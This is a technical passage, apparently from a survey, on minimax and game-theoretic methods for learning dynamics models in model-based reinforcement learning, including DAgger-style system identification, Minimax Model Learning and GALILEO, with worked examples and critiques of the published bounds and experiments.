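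$$\min_{\hat r}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\big|V_\pi(r)-V_\pi(\hat r)\big|.$$

When both the reward and transition models are learned, the simulation lemma gains a term for the reward error. This term scales linearly with the effective horizon, while the transition error term scales with its square. For problems with a single decision, Agarwal and Zhang had already suggested fitting a reward model to the worst reweighting of the data over a set of policies. Dann and colleagues test their method only on control tasks, without human preferences. Preferences would raise a further difficulty, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change comparisons between trajectories of equal length. At $\gamma=0.99$, however, it changes every policy's value by 100 times that constant.

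## Solving the game by repeated play

In a minimax problem, the learner's best model and the adversary's worst-case policy depend on each other, so repeated play lets both players adapt over many rounds. In each round, the adversary chooses a policy, the learner incurs the current model's loss on that policy's data, and the learner then refits the model to the data from all rounds so far.

The three-action example, with its single success probability $q$ for both gambles, shows how such play can find the minimax model. Suppose the adversary always picks the gamble with the larger error and the learner refits by least squares. If the first pick is A, $q$ becomes 0.9. The error on B is now larger, so the adversary picks B, and refitting gives 0.5, where the two errors are equal. If the adversary picks A in a tie, $q$ moves to 0.633, back to 0.5, then to 0.58 and back again. By round 101, $q$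 moves only from 0.5, the minimax answer, to 0.504.

### Online regret

Let $\ell_t(\hat P)$ be the loss of model $\hat P$ on the data of round $t$, and let $\hat P_t$ be the model that the learner uses in that round. The learner's online regret after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\hat P_t)-\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\hat P).$$

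A learning rule is "no-regret" if $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$ goes to zero no matter how the adversary plays. The total loss can still be large, because the best single model may be poor.

Refitting to all past data is called follow-the-leader. With squared error, its regret grows only logarithmically in $T$, but with absolute error it can fail. In the example, the best fit to absolute error is whichever of 0.9 and 0.1 has come up more often. If the learner keeps its old prediction in a tie, the adversary can always pick the other gamble, so the learner has an error of 0.8 in every round, while a constant prediction of 0.5 would have an error of 0.4. The usual remedy is a penalty that discourages large changes between rounds. The failure matters for model learning because total variation is an absolute error. For the two gambles, it equals the absolute difference between the true and predicted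 probabilities.

### Ross and Bagnell's algorithm

Control engineers worked in rounds long before anyone described the process as a game. They fitted a model, designed a controller, tested it, and recorded more data if it performed badly. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved in 2005 that a loop of this kind produces a controller that matches the expert who supplied the first demonstrations, if the candidate models include the true system. Ross and Bagnell (2012) removed this condition in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where "agnostic" means that no candidate has to be correct.

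They adapted DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced for programs that copy an expert. Such a program drifts into situations that the expert never met, so DAgger runs the program, records the situations it reaches, and retrains it on all the data so far. The version for dynamics models works as follows:

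1. Find a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, in the current model.
2. Collect transitions from the real environment, half of them by running this policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution over state-action pairs, such as an expert's demonstrations.
3. Refit the model to all the transitions collected so far, or update it with another no-regret rule.
4. After $N$ rounds, return the best policy found, or a mixture that picks one of the $N$ policies at random at the start of each trajectory.

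The policy player here exposes some of the model's errors through model exploitation, although exposing errors is not its objective. The next round's data then correct those errors.

Let $\pi'$ be any policy to compare with, and let $c_{\pi'}$ be its largest density ratio relative to the exploration distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1 and errors in total variation, the guarantee is

$$V_{\pi'}(P)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}V_{\pi_n}(P)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{plan}}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,c_{\pi'}\,\big(\epsilon_{\text{model}}+\epsilon_{\text{regret}}\big).$$

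The sum on the left is the value of the mixture, and the best of the $N$ policies does at least as well. The planning error $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the average amount by which $\pi'$ outperforms the chosen policy inside the model. The modelling error $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the lowest average error that any single candidate model achieves on the combined data from all rounds. The last term, $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$, is the online regret per round, which typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

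The even split of the data explains the form of the bound. By the simulation lemma, comparing $\pi_n$ with $\pi'$ requires accurate predictions on data from both policies. Half of each round's data comes from $\pi_n$, so the error on that half is at most twice the round's average. The other half comes from the exploration distribution, and the error on data from $\pi'$ is at most $c_{\pi'}$ times the error on this half. If exploration data made up only a small part of the total, the learner could fit the data from its own policies well and ignore the rest.

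Ross and Bagnell contrast the repeated method with a "batch" method that fits one model to exploration data and plans in it once. The batch method's bound also contains the density ratio of the learned policy, which nobody knows beforehand, so the safest choice is to explore uniformly, despite the large coverage constant. The repeated method only needs the exploration data to cover a good comparison policy, so demonstrations by a competent operator can be enough.

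The three-action example shows what happens when every candidate model is poor. If the exploration data are the original 99 to 1 mix, the planner starts with $q=0.892$ and chooses B. Adding an equal amount of data on B lowers $q$ to 0.496, and the planner switches to C. Trials of C contain no information about $q$, so the exploration data raise it to 0.628 and the planner returns to B. In the long run $q$ settles near 0.6, and the planner keeps switching, choosing B in about 58% of rounds. The best policy found is C, with a reward of 0.6. The mixture of policies has a reward of about 0.31, and the last policy has a reward of 0.6 or 0.1, depending on when the process stops.

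The model's average error on the data rises from 0.016 at the start to about 0.3, which is at least a warning sign. Ross and Bagnell point out that their method either finds good policies or shows that no candidate model fits the combined data, in which case the practitioner needs a better set of models.

Their experiments used a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, and linear or time-varying linear models. The tasks were hovering and a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis while pointing at it. They tried three exploration distributions: noise around the desired path, an expert controller, and the same controller with added noise. Over 20 repetitions, the repeated method eventually flew well with all three distributions. In each hovering test, the batch method flew well with only one. Abbeel's method, which uses expert data only in the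 first round, improved and then levelled off.

The clearest support for the agnostic claim is a hovering test with delayed controls, which no model based on the current state alone can represent exactly. The learned controller also hovered better than the expert, which came from linearising the true simulator around the hover position. Noise often pushed the helicopter away from that position, and the learned model fitted the states the helicopter actually reached. These tests all used one simulator, and the exploration data relied on knowledge of the desired path or on a controller that could already do the task.

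*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) credits this method as the first practical model-based algorithm whose guarantee does not require the set of models to include the true one. The paper extends a later variant, which trains the model on its own predicted states to limit compounding error, by adding a learned reward. The extension does not guarantee the best combination of dynamics and reward models, because it trains the dynamics model without accounting for errors in the reward model.

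In *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023) identify two weaknesses in the 2012 scheme. Finding the best policy in every new model can require computation exponential in the effective horizon, and log loss ignores how the model's predictions affect decisions, which is the same objection that motivates value-aware learning.

Vemula and colleagues rewrite the difference between the expert's and the learner's values using only the learner's value function in the model, which a program can compute. The older formula also contains the expert's value function in the model, which is unknown. With the new formula, the learner only has to find a policy that changing any single action would not improve much, at states drawn from the exploration distribution. They prove tighter bounds than those of 2012 and report using less data and computation on simulated benchmarks.

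### From online regret to the value gap

Dann and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the value gap and let the policies come from any adversary. In round $t$ the adversary plays $\pi_t$, the learner plays $\hat P_t$, and the loss $\ell_t$ is the log loss averaged over the occupancy measure of $\pi_t$ in the real environment. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with occupancy measures that add up to 1, their Theorem 3 is

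$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|V_{\pi_t}(P)-V_{\pi_t}(\hat P_t)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac12\left(\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal M}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\hat P)+\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T}{T}\right)}.$$

The left side is the average value gap, with each round's model tested on that round's policy. The factor before the root comes from the simulation lemma, and the root comes from the inequality between total variation and KL divergence. The first term inside the root is the approximation term, which is the average loss of the best single model in hindsight. The second is the online regret per round. The theorem assumes exact losses, so estimating them from $m$ samples adds an error that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt m$.

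As stated, the bound does not go to zero even for a perfect model, because log loss includes the entropy of the environment. If every transition is a fair coin flip and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound for a perfect model is 53, although no value can exceed 10. Even a 0.4% chance per step of a second outcome gives a bound of 10.3, which is still above the largest possible value.

This comes from the proof in the appendix, which first bounds the gap by the KL divergence, equal to the loss minus the entropy, and then drops the entropy because it is never negative in discrete spaces. Entropy can be negative in continuous spaces, so Dann and colleagues say to work with the KL divergence directly there. Using it also fixes the bound in discrete spaces. The entropy is the same for every model, so subtracting it leaves the regret unchanged and turns the approximation term into the lowest average KL divergence,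 which matches their description of that term in the main text. The repaired bound goes to zero when the candidates include the true model and the learner has no regret. Ross and Bagnell had already subtracted the true system's loss in 2012.

Even after this repair, the guarantee covers only the policies that the adversary played. If the adversary repeats one harmless policy for a thousand rounds, the learner gets a small average gap but no information about other policies. The result is much stronger if each $\pi_t$ is the worst policy for $\hat P_t$. The left side is then an average of worst-case gaps, so at least one of the $T$ models has a worst-case gap no larger than the bound. But finding the worst policy in every round is often computationally hard.

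The square root also slows progress. If regret grows like $\sqrt T$ and the approximation term is zero, halving the guaranteed gap takes 16 times as many rounds. Dann and colleagues argue that this is a real drawback of log loss that training on total variation would avoid. In their example, the true success probability in each round is usually 0.25 and occasionally 0.75. Log loss leads the learner to predict the mean of these values, while total variation leads it to predict the median. With 10,000 rounds and a 10% chance of the higher value, the average total variation is about 0.09 for the mean and 0.05 for the median.

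In model learning, however, the environment stays the same from round to round. The example applies only if the model has to use one prediction for situations that differ, like the shared $q$ for the two gambles. It also concerns average error. The median is wrong by 0.5 in the rare case, slightly more than the mean is, so a learner that minimized worst-case error would not choose the median.

### The regularised game

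Theorem 11 of Dann and colleagues concerns a game in which the second player chooses a distribution $d$ over state-action pairs directly, without having to find a policy that produces it. The payoff is

$$G(\hat P,d)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d}\big[W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,u),$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, $u$ is a reference distribution and $\lambda>0$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The model player minimises this and the distribution player maximises it. Suppose there are two state-action pairs with errors 0.1 and 0.5, and $u$ weights them equally. At $\lambda=0.2$ the best reply puts 88% of the weight on the worse pair. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the share approaches 100%.

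Let $\bar P$ and $\bar d$ be the averages of the models and distributions played over $T$ rounds. Then

$$\max_{d}G(\bar P,d)-\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal M}G(\hat P,\bar d)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{model}}+\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{dist}}}{T}.$$

To prove this, they add the two players' regrets, which cancels the payoffs of the actual play, and then replace averages of payoffs with payoffs of averages. The largest payoff an opponent could get against $\bar P$ therefore exceeds the minimax value by at most the right-hand side. Unlike Theorem 3, this bound applies to one model and every distribution, and it includes the penalty.

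Replacing the averages requires a payoff that is convex in the model's predicted distributions. If two models predict different distributions for the next state, a half-and-half mixture of the predictions has a Wasserstein error no larger than the average of the two errors. The model $\bar P$ mixes predictions in this way. To simulate a step, it picks one of the $T$ models at random and samples from that model's prediction.

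Averaging the networks' weights generally does not produce the mixture of their predictions. For example, a network that computes $w_2w_1x$ outputs $x$ with weights $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, but the average of these weights is $(0,0)$, which gives 0 for every input. The mixture may also lie outside the set of candidates, since a mixture of two bell curves is generally not a bell curve.

This limits how far the theorem applies to training in practice. Dann and colleagues contrast their convex game with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. GAN losses are not convex in the networks' weights. Their own models and critics are also neural networks, so the contrast holds only for distributions. In their main control experiments, the final simulator is a second network trained by log loss on the collected data, not the averaged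 model in the theorem. They also do not show that their rule for choosing data, which samples pairs in proportion to their current error, has no regret.

They tested stability directly on one task, a simulated hopping robot, with five runs of each method. When they limited the weight of any actively chosen sample to 3, the error in difficult regions was 0.077. A limit of 10 gave 0.119, with more variation between runs, and maximum likelihood training gave 0.140. Stability therefore depends partly on this limit, which the experimenter has to choose.

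### Averages and the last model

Theorem 11, which Dann and colleagues say rules out cycling, does so only for the averages, and the models themselves may keep changing. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always respond to each other's past moves can cycle through the three options forever while the frequency of each approaches one third. If the models cycle like this, someone who keeps only the latest one when training stops has the equivalent of a single move.

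Ross and Bagnell state that the last policy is nearly as good as the mixture if the state-action distributions of successive policies settle into a small region, but they do not guarantee that this happens. In their helicopter tests, which evaluated the policy after each round, the last policies did well.

*Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2022) studied MBPO, a widely used method that trains its policy on short trajectories generated by a learned model. In simulated walking and running tasks, the last model had higher error on fresh data from the current policy than on data from all past policies, and training it to convergence did not remove the difference. This is compatible with low regret, because a model can have low average error over a hundred policies and still have high error on the newest one, the policy it will train next.

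Their remedy gives more weight to data from old policies that act like the current one, and they report faster learning and better final performance. But a model trained mainly to fit the current policy is somewhat less accurate elsewhere, so it is a less suitable simulator for judging many different policies.

### Leader and follower

Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, look for a single policy and model that suit each other. The policy player maximises its return in the model, and the model player minimises the KL divergence on real data collected by that policy. This is not a minimax game, because the two players' objectives are not direct opposites.

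Suppose the policy is within $\epsilon_\pi$ of optimal in the model, and the model's KL divergence on the policy's data is at most $\epsilon_M$ at every time step. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the policy regret is at most

$$\epsilon_\pi+\frac{2\gamma\sqrt{\epsilon_M}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}\big(d_{\pi^*}^{P},d_{\pi^*}^{\hat P}\big),$$

where the last term compares the occupancy measures of the best policy $\pi^*$ in reality and in the model. More planning and more data reduce the first two terms, but neither player has any reason to reduce the third. In the three-action example, suppose the model has separate success probabilities for A and B and wrongly sets both to 0.5. As with the minimax model, the planner then chooses C. The new data concern only C, which the model predicts perfectly. Neither player can do better by changing alone, yet A would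 pay 0.72. Ross and Bagnell's exploration data would correct this error by continuing to include trials of A.

To find such a pair, Rajeswaran and colleagues turn the problem into a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, anticipating the follower's best reply. According to Murphy, the main advantage is that some gradient methods for such games provably converge to a local optimum. The leader's full gradient includes a term for how the follower's reply would change. Rajeswaran and colleagues drop this term, which leaves a simple schedule in which the follower learns quickly and the leader slowly.

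When the policy leads, each round refits the model thoroughly to recent data and then improves the policy a little. When the model leads, each round optimises the policy thoroughly and then adjusts the model a little, in practice by training briefly on all past data. This version is close to Ross and Bagnell's algorithm without the exploration data. The experiments compared both versions with two schedules that have no leader, on four simulated robot tasks with five runs each.

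| Schedule | Model update | Policy update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy as leader | Thorough, on recent data | Small | Stable, and the fastest |
| Model as leader | Small, on all data | Thorough | Stable, somewhat slower |
| Both cautious | Small | Small | Near 100% success in the end, but much slower |
| Both aggressive | Thorough | Thorough | No consistent progress |

All four schedules used the same kinds of networks and the same policy optimiser, so the comparison is good evidence that the relative speed of the two players matters. It is weaker evidence about Stackelberg theory, because the algorithms omit the term that accounts for how the follower responds to the leader. On standard benchmarks, Rajeswaran and colleagues report that the policy-as-leader version needed about half as much data as MBPO and a tenth as much as the other methods. They took the results for the competing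 methods from an earlier publication and used only three tasks.

The experimenters also changed the problem halfway through training. When they changed the length of a robot arm's forearm, the policy-as-leader version recovered faster because it soon discarded the outdated data. The model-as-leader version recovered faster when they moved the targets. It had kept data from many policies, and its model was accurate over a wider area. The second result is more relevant to a simulator that has to work for policies not yet trained.

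When several models fit the leading policy's data equally well, the standard definition has the leader optimize against the worst of them. Rajeswaran and colleagues approximate the set of equally good models with an ensemble of four networks. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the leader–follower approach to fixed datasets, using the full derivative that the 2020 algorithms simplified.

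## Reweighting a fixed dataset

Repeated play needs new real data for every policy that the adversary chooses. A hospital with old patient records or a company with last year's delivery logs cannot supply it. The adversary can still change how much each recorded transition counts in the training loss. If a policy visits a state-action pair 100 times as often as the pair appears in the data, multiplying the loss on its records by 100 gives them the influence they would have in the policy's own data. For any function $g$,

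$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_\pi}[g(s,a)]=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_{\text{data}}}[w_\pi(s,a)\,g(s,a)],$$

where $w_\pi$ is the density ratio. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

In the three-action example, where 99% of the records concern A and 1% concern B, each record of B has a weight of 100 and each record of A a weight of 0 under the policy that always chooses B. The equation is exact for unlimited data, but a sample of 1,000 records contains only about ten of B, and the weights multiply the sampling error in those ten. Since B succeeds one time in ten, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is a success.

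### From the value gap to a loss on recorded data

Voloshin and colleagues apply importance sampling to the exact form of the simulation lemma, which averages the cost of each wrong prediction over the real occupancy measure of policy $\pi$. Moving the average to the data gives

$$V_\pi(\hat P)-V_\pi(P)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\text{data}}\Big[w_\pi(s,a)\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\hat V(x)-\hat V(s')\Big)\Big].$$

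The real transition function now enters only through the recorded next states $s'$ and the density ratio. The ratio is unknown, because it depends on how often $\pi$ would visit each pair in reality. The value function $\hat V$ can be computed for any given model, but it changes whenever the model does. Voloshin and colleagues therefore let an adversary choose both, the ratio from a weight class $\mathcal W$ and the value function from a value class $\mathcal V$. Their loss is

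$$\mathcal L(w,V,\hat P)=\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\text{data}}\Big[w(s,a)\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}V(x)-V(s')\Big)\Big],$$

and Minimax Model Learning picks the model that solves

$$\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal M}\;\max_{w\in\mathcal W,\,V\in\mathcal V}\;\big|\mathcal L(w,V,\hat P)\big|.$$

The weight class describes the places where a policy might go, and the value class describes which errors matter there.

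The three-action example shows the effect of the weight class $\mathcal W$. If $\mathcal W$ contains only the constant 1, the adversary cannot reweight the data, and the loss is zero at $q=0.890$, close to the least-squares answer of 0.892. At this $q$, the model slightly undervalues A and greatly overvalues B, but the two errors cancel when weighted by the proportions of the data. If $\mathcal W$ instead contains the density ratios of "always A" and "always B", the errors can no longer cancel, and the minimax answer is $q=0.456$, which minimizes the worst value gap.

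The loss averages the differences before taking the absolute value, so one recorded next state per state-action pair is enough. Voloshin and colleagues illustrate why the order matters with an example in which the next state is "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" otherwise. Minimax Model Learning recovers the probability of 0.3, but a learner that takes the worst value function and the absolute error separately for each recorded outcome minimizes its loss by predicting "up" with probability 0, for the same reason that the median minimizes absolute error.

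With finitely many states and actions, an unrestricted model and a sufficiently rich adversary, Minimax Model Learning produces the same model as maximum likelihood training, even on a small sample. Reweighting matters only when improving the fit at one state-action pair worsens it at another, as happens with the shared $q$.

### Guarantees for evaluation and planning

Theorem 3.1 of Voloshin and colleagues concerns the evaluation of one policy $\pi$. It assumes that the data cover every pair the policy visits. It also assumes that, for every candidate model, the classes contain at least one of two combinations:

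- the policy's density ratio in the real environment, together with its value function in the model; or
- its density ratio in the model, together with its value function in the real environment.

If $\hat P$ is the model that solves the minimax problem, then

$$\big|V_\pi(\hat P)-V_\pi(P)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\min_{P'\in\mathcal M}\max_{w,V}\big|\mathcal L(w,V,P')\big|.$$

(Their occupancy measure omits the factor $1-\gamma$, so the constant in their version is just $\gamma$.) When the candidates include the real environment, the right-hand side is zero. The appendix proof is written for an arbitrary candidate, but the bound cannot hold for every candidate, since a bad one can have a large value gap. The steps are valid for the minimising model, which is the only one the theorem covers.

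Theorem 4.1 shows that if $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the chosen model, its regret is at most twice the bound above. The classes must now contain the ratios and value functions of the best policy in the real environment and of the best policy in each candidate model. They don't need to cover every possible policy, because a planner only produces policies that are optimal in some candidate.

A practitioner can check part of these assumptions. Before any data arrive, they can compute the value function of $\pi$ in each candidate model, and also its density ratio if the data distribution is known. But the theorem also needs either the density ratio or the value function in the real environment, and neither is available. If the classes don't contain the right combination, the computed worst loss can be smaller than the true value gap, so a low loss no longer guarantees a small gap.

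Finite data add further error terms to the bound. One is proportional to $C_{\mathcal W}C_{\mathcal V}/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of records and $C_{\mathcal W}$ and $C_{\mathcal V}$ are the largest weight and the largest value in their respective classes. If the largest weight rises from 1 to 100, keeping this term the same requires 10,000 times as much data. With a larger weight class, the bound covers more policies but is looser for a given dataset.

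### Experiments with Minimax Model Learning

In their first experiment, Voloshin and colleagues used a one-dimensional system in which the next state is $s-0.5a$ plus slight noise. All the candidate models were noiseless, so none was exactly right. Maximum likelihood training picked the true coefficients. When used to evaluate a single policy, Minimax Model Learning picked different coefficients, which compensated for the missing noise and gave a smaller value gap. That model was less suitable for planning, because a policy optimised in it would have performed worse in the real system. As they added policies to the weight class, the average and worst value gaps grew, until Minimax Model Learning also chose the true coefficients.

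The other two experiments used neural networks. Training a second network as the adversary is difficult, so Voloshin and colleagues used a kernel, a function that measures how similar two transitions are. If the products $w(s,a)V(s')$ range over all functions of limited size that the kernel can express, the worst case has a closed-form formula. The formula compares recorded transitions with predicted ones and is small when the two sets are similar. It makes training much easier but contains no information about the policy that the model will later evaluate. The guarantee depends on whether the kernel's smooth functions include the right product of ratio and value function.

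On Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the method's error in estimating a policy's value was nearly ten times smaller than with maximum likelihood training. The shift between policies was mild, because the behaviour policy and the evaluated policy came from the same trained network and differed only in how randomly they chose actions.

The third experiment trained policies to control an inverted pendulum. It combined each way of training the model with MOReL, which fits four models and ends an imagined trajectory with a large penalty wherever they disagree. With little data, only Minimax Model Learning produced policies better than the behaviour policy, and with more data it came close to the optimum. The way the results were reported raised the scores of every method. For each dataset, the experimenters ran the policy optimiser three times and kept the best result. They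 then plotted the running maximum as the dataset grew, so a curve could never fall. The comparison between methods is still informative, but it is based on five seeds of one small task.

### Selection bias of the behaviour policy

Chen and colleagues address the selection bias that arises when data come from a single behaviour policy whose actions depend closely on the state. In their ball example, the controller pushed hardest when the ball was low, so an ordinary model predicted that strong pushes lower the ball.

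Only the records in which the controller departs from its usual rule can distinguish the true explanation from the false one. If a push is 0.05 stronger than usual for that height, the false explanation mispredicts the next height by 0.75. The random variation in the ball's movement is larger than this, so correcting the mistake barely improves the average loss. A policy that chose pushes independently of the height would reveal the mistake immediately.

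Inverse propensity weighting divides each record's loss by the probability that the behaviour policy would choose the recorded action. It is a standard method in medical statistics for a related problem, in which doctors give a treatment mostly to the sickest patients, and it makes the data resemble those from a trial with random treatment. The weighting corrects for the choice of actions in a single decision. Over many steps, a new policy also changes which states occur, and the weights depend on that policy.

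Chen and colleagues therefore minimise the worst prediction loss over policies, with density ratios as weights so that the average runs over recorded data.

The first test of the idea used data that would be unavailable in the offline setting, generated by controllers with many different target lines. In each round, the model was trained on whichever controller's data it predicted worst. The resulting model had a small error on every set and predicted the right response to a push. GALILEO, the practical algorithm, aims to get the same benefit using only the original controller's data.

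### The squared penalty and the weights

An unrestricted adversary would choose the single pair with the largest loss, which is impractical to find in a continuous space. Some methods average over the worst few per cent of cases (CVaR) or confine the adversary to a ball of distributions around the data. Chen and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the objective, equal to $\alpha/2$ times the squared norm of the adversary's distribution (the integral of its square). With 1,000 pairs, the squared norm is 1 for a distribution concentrated on one pair and 0.001 for an even spread, so the penalty discourages concentration.

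Let $g(s,a)$ be the model's expected log loss at a pair. The adversary now maximises

$$\int d(s,a)\,g(s,a)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\int d(s,a)^2.$$

Completing the square turns this into a constant minus $\frac{\alpha}{2}\int(d-g/\alpha)^2$, so the best choice is $d=g/\alpha$. For the shares to add up to 1, $\alpha$ must equal the integral of $g$. The adversary then weights each pair in proportion to its loss:

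$$d(s,a)\;\propto\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)+H(P(\cdot\mid s,a)).$$

If two pairs have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, their shares are 25% and 75%. Without the penalty on the adversary, they would be 0% and 100%.

This solution has several weaknesses. The penalty's strength is tied to the model's total loss, so it changes whenever the model does, and the learner is therefore not playing one fixed game. The distribution may also be one that no policy can produce, for instance if it puts a large share on a state that is hard to reach. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the distribution as that of an "ideal" best response. The entropy term also draws the adversary towards noise. In continuous spaces, entropy can be negative, so the formula can give negative shares.

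The KL divergence requires the true transition probabilities, which the learner does not have. Chen and colleagues rewrite it in terms of two things it can sample. One is the distribution of recorded transitions, $d_{\text{data}}$. The other is $\hat d$, the distribution that results from running the behaviour policy inside the current model. They obtain a weight for each recorded transition,

$$W(s,a,s')=f\!\left(\frac{\hat d(s,a,s')}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a,s')}\right)-f\!\left(\frac{\hat d(s,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a)}\right)+H(P(\cdot\mid s,a)),$$

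where $f$ is a decreasing convex function. With $f=-\log$, the first two terms reduce to $\log\big(P(s'\mid s,a)/\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)$. A transition that the model considers half as likely as it really is gets $\log 2=0.69$ plus the entropy.

In the derivation, the learner then minimises the log loss weighted by $W/(\alpha\,d_{\text{data}}(s,a))$. Dividing by the data density cancels the effect of how often each state-action pair occurs, so a region with 1% of the records can have more than 1% of the influence.

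### Two discriminators and the final algorithm

The ratios inside $f$ are also unknown, and GALILEO estimates them with two discriminators. These are critics that output the probability that their input is real. The first, $D_0(s,a,s')$, judges whole transitions. The second, $D_1(s,a)$, judges only the state and action, so that the model is not blamed for reaching an unusual state when its prediction from there is good. The difference $A=\log D_0-\log D_1$ measures how realistic the prediction itself is. The model is then trained to maximise

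$$\mathbb E_{\hat d}\big[A\,\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(H-A)\,\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

The first term comes from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to behave like a demonstrator. Here the model replaces the policy and learns to produce next states that the discriminators classify as real. The second term is a weighted version of maximum likelihood training.

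In full, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a policy to imitate the behaviour policy, and keep its randomness above a small minimum so that it occasionally tries unrecorded actions.
2. Initialise the model.
3. Run the imitated policy inside the model to generate trajectories.
4. Train the two discriminators to separate these trajectories from the recorded ones, with a little noise added to their inputs.
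5. Estimate the total future realism that follows each prediction, so that an error that spoils later steps counts for more than an isolated one.
6. Compute a gradient for the first term with a standard policy-optimisation method.
7. Compute a gradient for the second term. If the average output of $D_0$ on generated transitions is outside the range 0.4 to 0.6, use ordinary maximum likelihood instead.
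8. Shrink the gradient from step 7 if it is larger than the one from step 6, update the model with both, and return to step 3.

The method never trains an adversarial policy. It runs only the imitation of the behaviour policy, and accounts for the worst case only through the weights on the data.

The weights have also lost much of their original meaning. Chen and colleagues drop the division by the data density because it is hard to estimate, and they admit that this adds bias. Without this division, a region with 1% of the records has 1% of the influence, apart from whatever $W$ adds. They also replace the environment's unknown entropy with the model's. Their approximation of $f$ is accurate only when the model's transitions are already close to the real ones, which is why step 7 includes a fallback.

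The derivation also contains an error. The formula calls for a function of the ratio of generated to recorded transitions, but a discriminator trained as in step 4 estimates that function for the inverse ratio. This reverses the intended effect of the weights on real data. Suppose a real transition appears one ninth as often in the model as in the data, and $D_1$ is 0.5. An ideal $D_0$ is then 0.9, so $A=0.59$ and the weight is $H-0.59$. If the transition appears nine times as often in the model as in the data, $D_0$ is 0.1 and the weight is $H+1.61$. The second term thus gives less weight to the transition that the model underestimates, when the adversary should give it more. The first term still rewards realistic predictions, so the algorithm can work well in practice, but its success is weak evidence for the minimax objective from which it was derived.

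### What GALILEO achieved

Chen and colleagues built nine versions of a task like the ball example, varying how often and how far the controller departed from its rule. They measured prediction error over the whole range of actions. The table gives the root mean squared error for three of the nine versions, averaged over three seeds. SCIGAN is an earlier adversarial method for estimating treatment effects.

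| Largest departure from the rule | Share of steps with a departure | Ordinary training | Inverse propensity weighting | SCIGAN | GALILEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.15 | 5.22 | 7.05 | 5.17 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 14.25 | 5.52 | 13.05 | 5.01 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 37.50 | 31.95 | 25.74 | 6.17 |

Ordinary training was as good as GALILEO when the controller explored widely, but its error was six times larger than GALILEO's when the controller explored very little. GALILEO also had the lowest error on eight of nine single-decision tasks based on cancer patients' data, with simulated responses to treatment.

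In tests that removed one component at a time, the model became worse without the added noise, the estimate of future realism or the likelihood term. Replacing the second discriminator with an average of the first made almost no difference.

In the next tests, the training data came from one mediocre policy for each of three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On data from other policies, GALILEO's prediction error was 17% to 37% lower than that of ordinary training, but still two to eleven times higher than its own error on the training data.

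Chen and colleagues tested GALILEO on off-policy evaluation, estimating the value of policies that did not collect the data, with ten unseen policies per robot. Its average normalised value gap was 0.37, against 0.48 for the best other method. The standard deviations across the three robots were 0.24 and 0.19, so the difference is small compared with the variation between tasks. GALILEO was clearly better at ranking policies, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.29, although the figure for the other methods omits HalfCheetah. None of the other methods simulates the environment, and their scores came from an earlier benchmark. The comparison suggests that a learned model can help with evaluation, but it cannot show that adversarial training improves the model.

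The planning test does include ordinary training. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm optimised policies inside each model, without the usual precautions against model exploitation. Compounding error made every model unusable at the normal task length of 1,000 steps, so the experimenters shortened the task to 10, 20 and 40 steps. On a scale where 100 is the return of policies trained in the real simulator, the averages were 51.1 for GALILEO, 41.8 for SCIGAN, 21.1 for ordinary training and 19.7 for inverse propensity weighting.

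SCIGAN has a generator and a discriminator but no weighted likelihood term, and Chen and colleagues describe it as a partial implementation of GALILEO. It achieved about two thirds of GALILEO's improvement over ordinary training. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to produce realistic transitions. Results varied greatly by robot. On Hopper at 40 steps, the policy from GALILEO scored 53.5 out of a possible 71.0, while the policy from the ordinary model scored 4.6. On HalfCheetah, every model failed, and the robot stood still or ran backwards.

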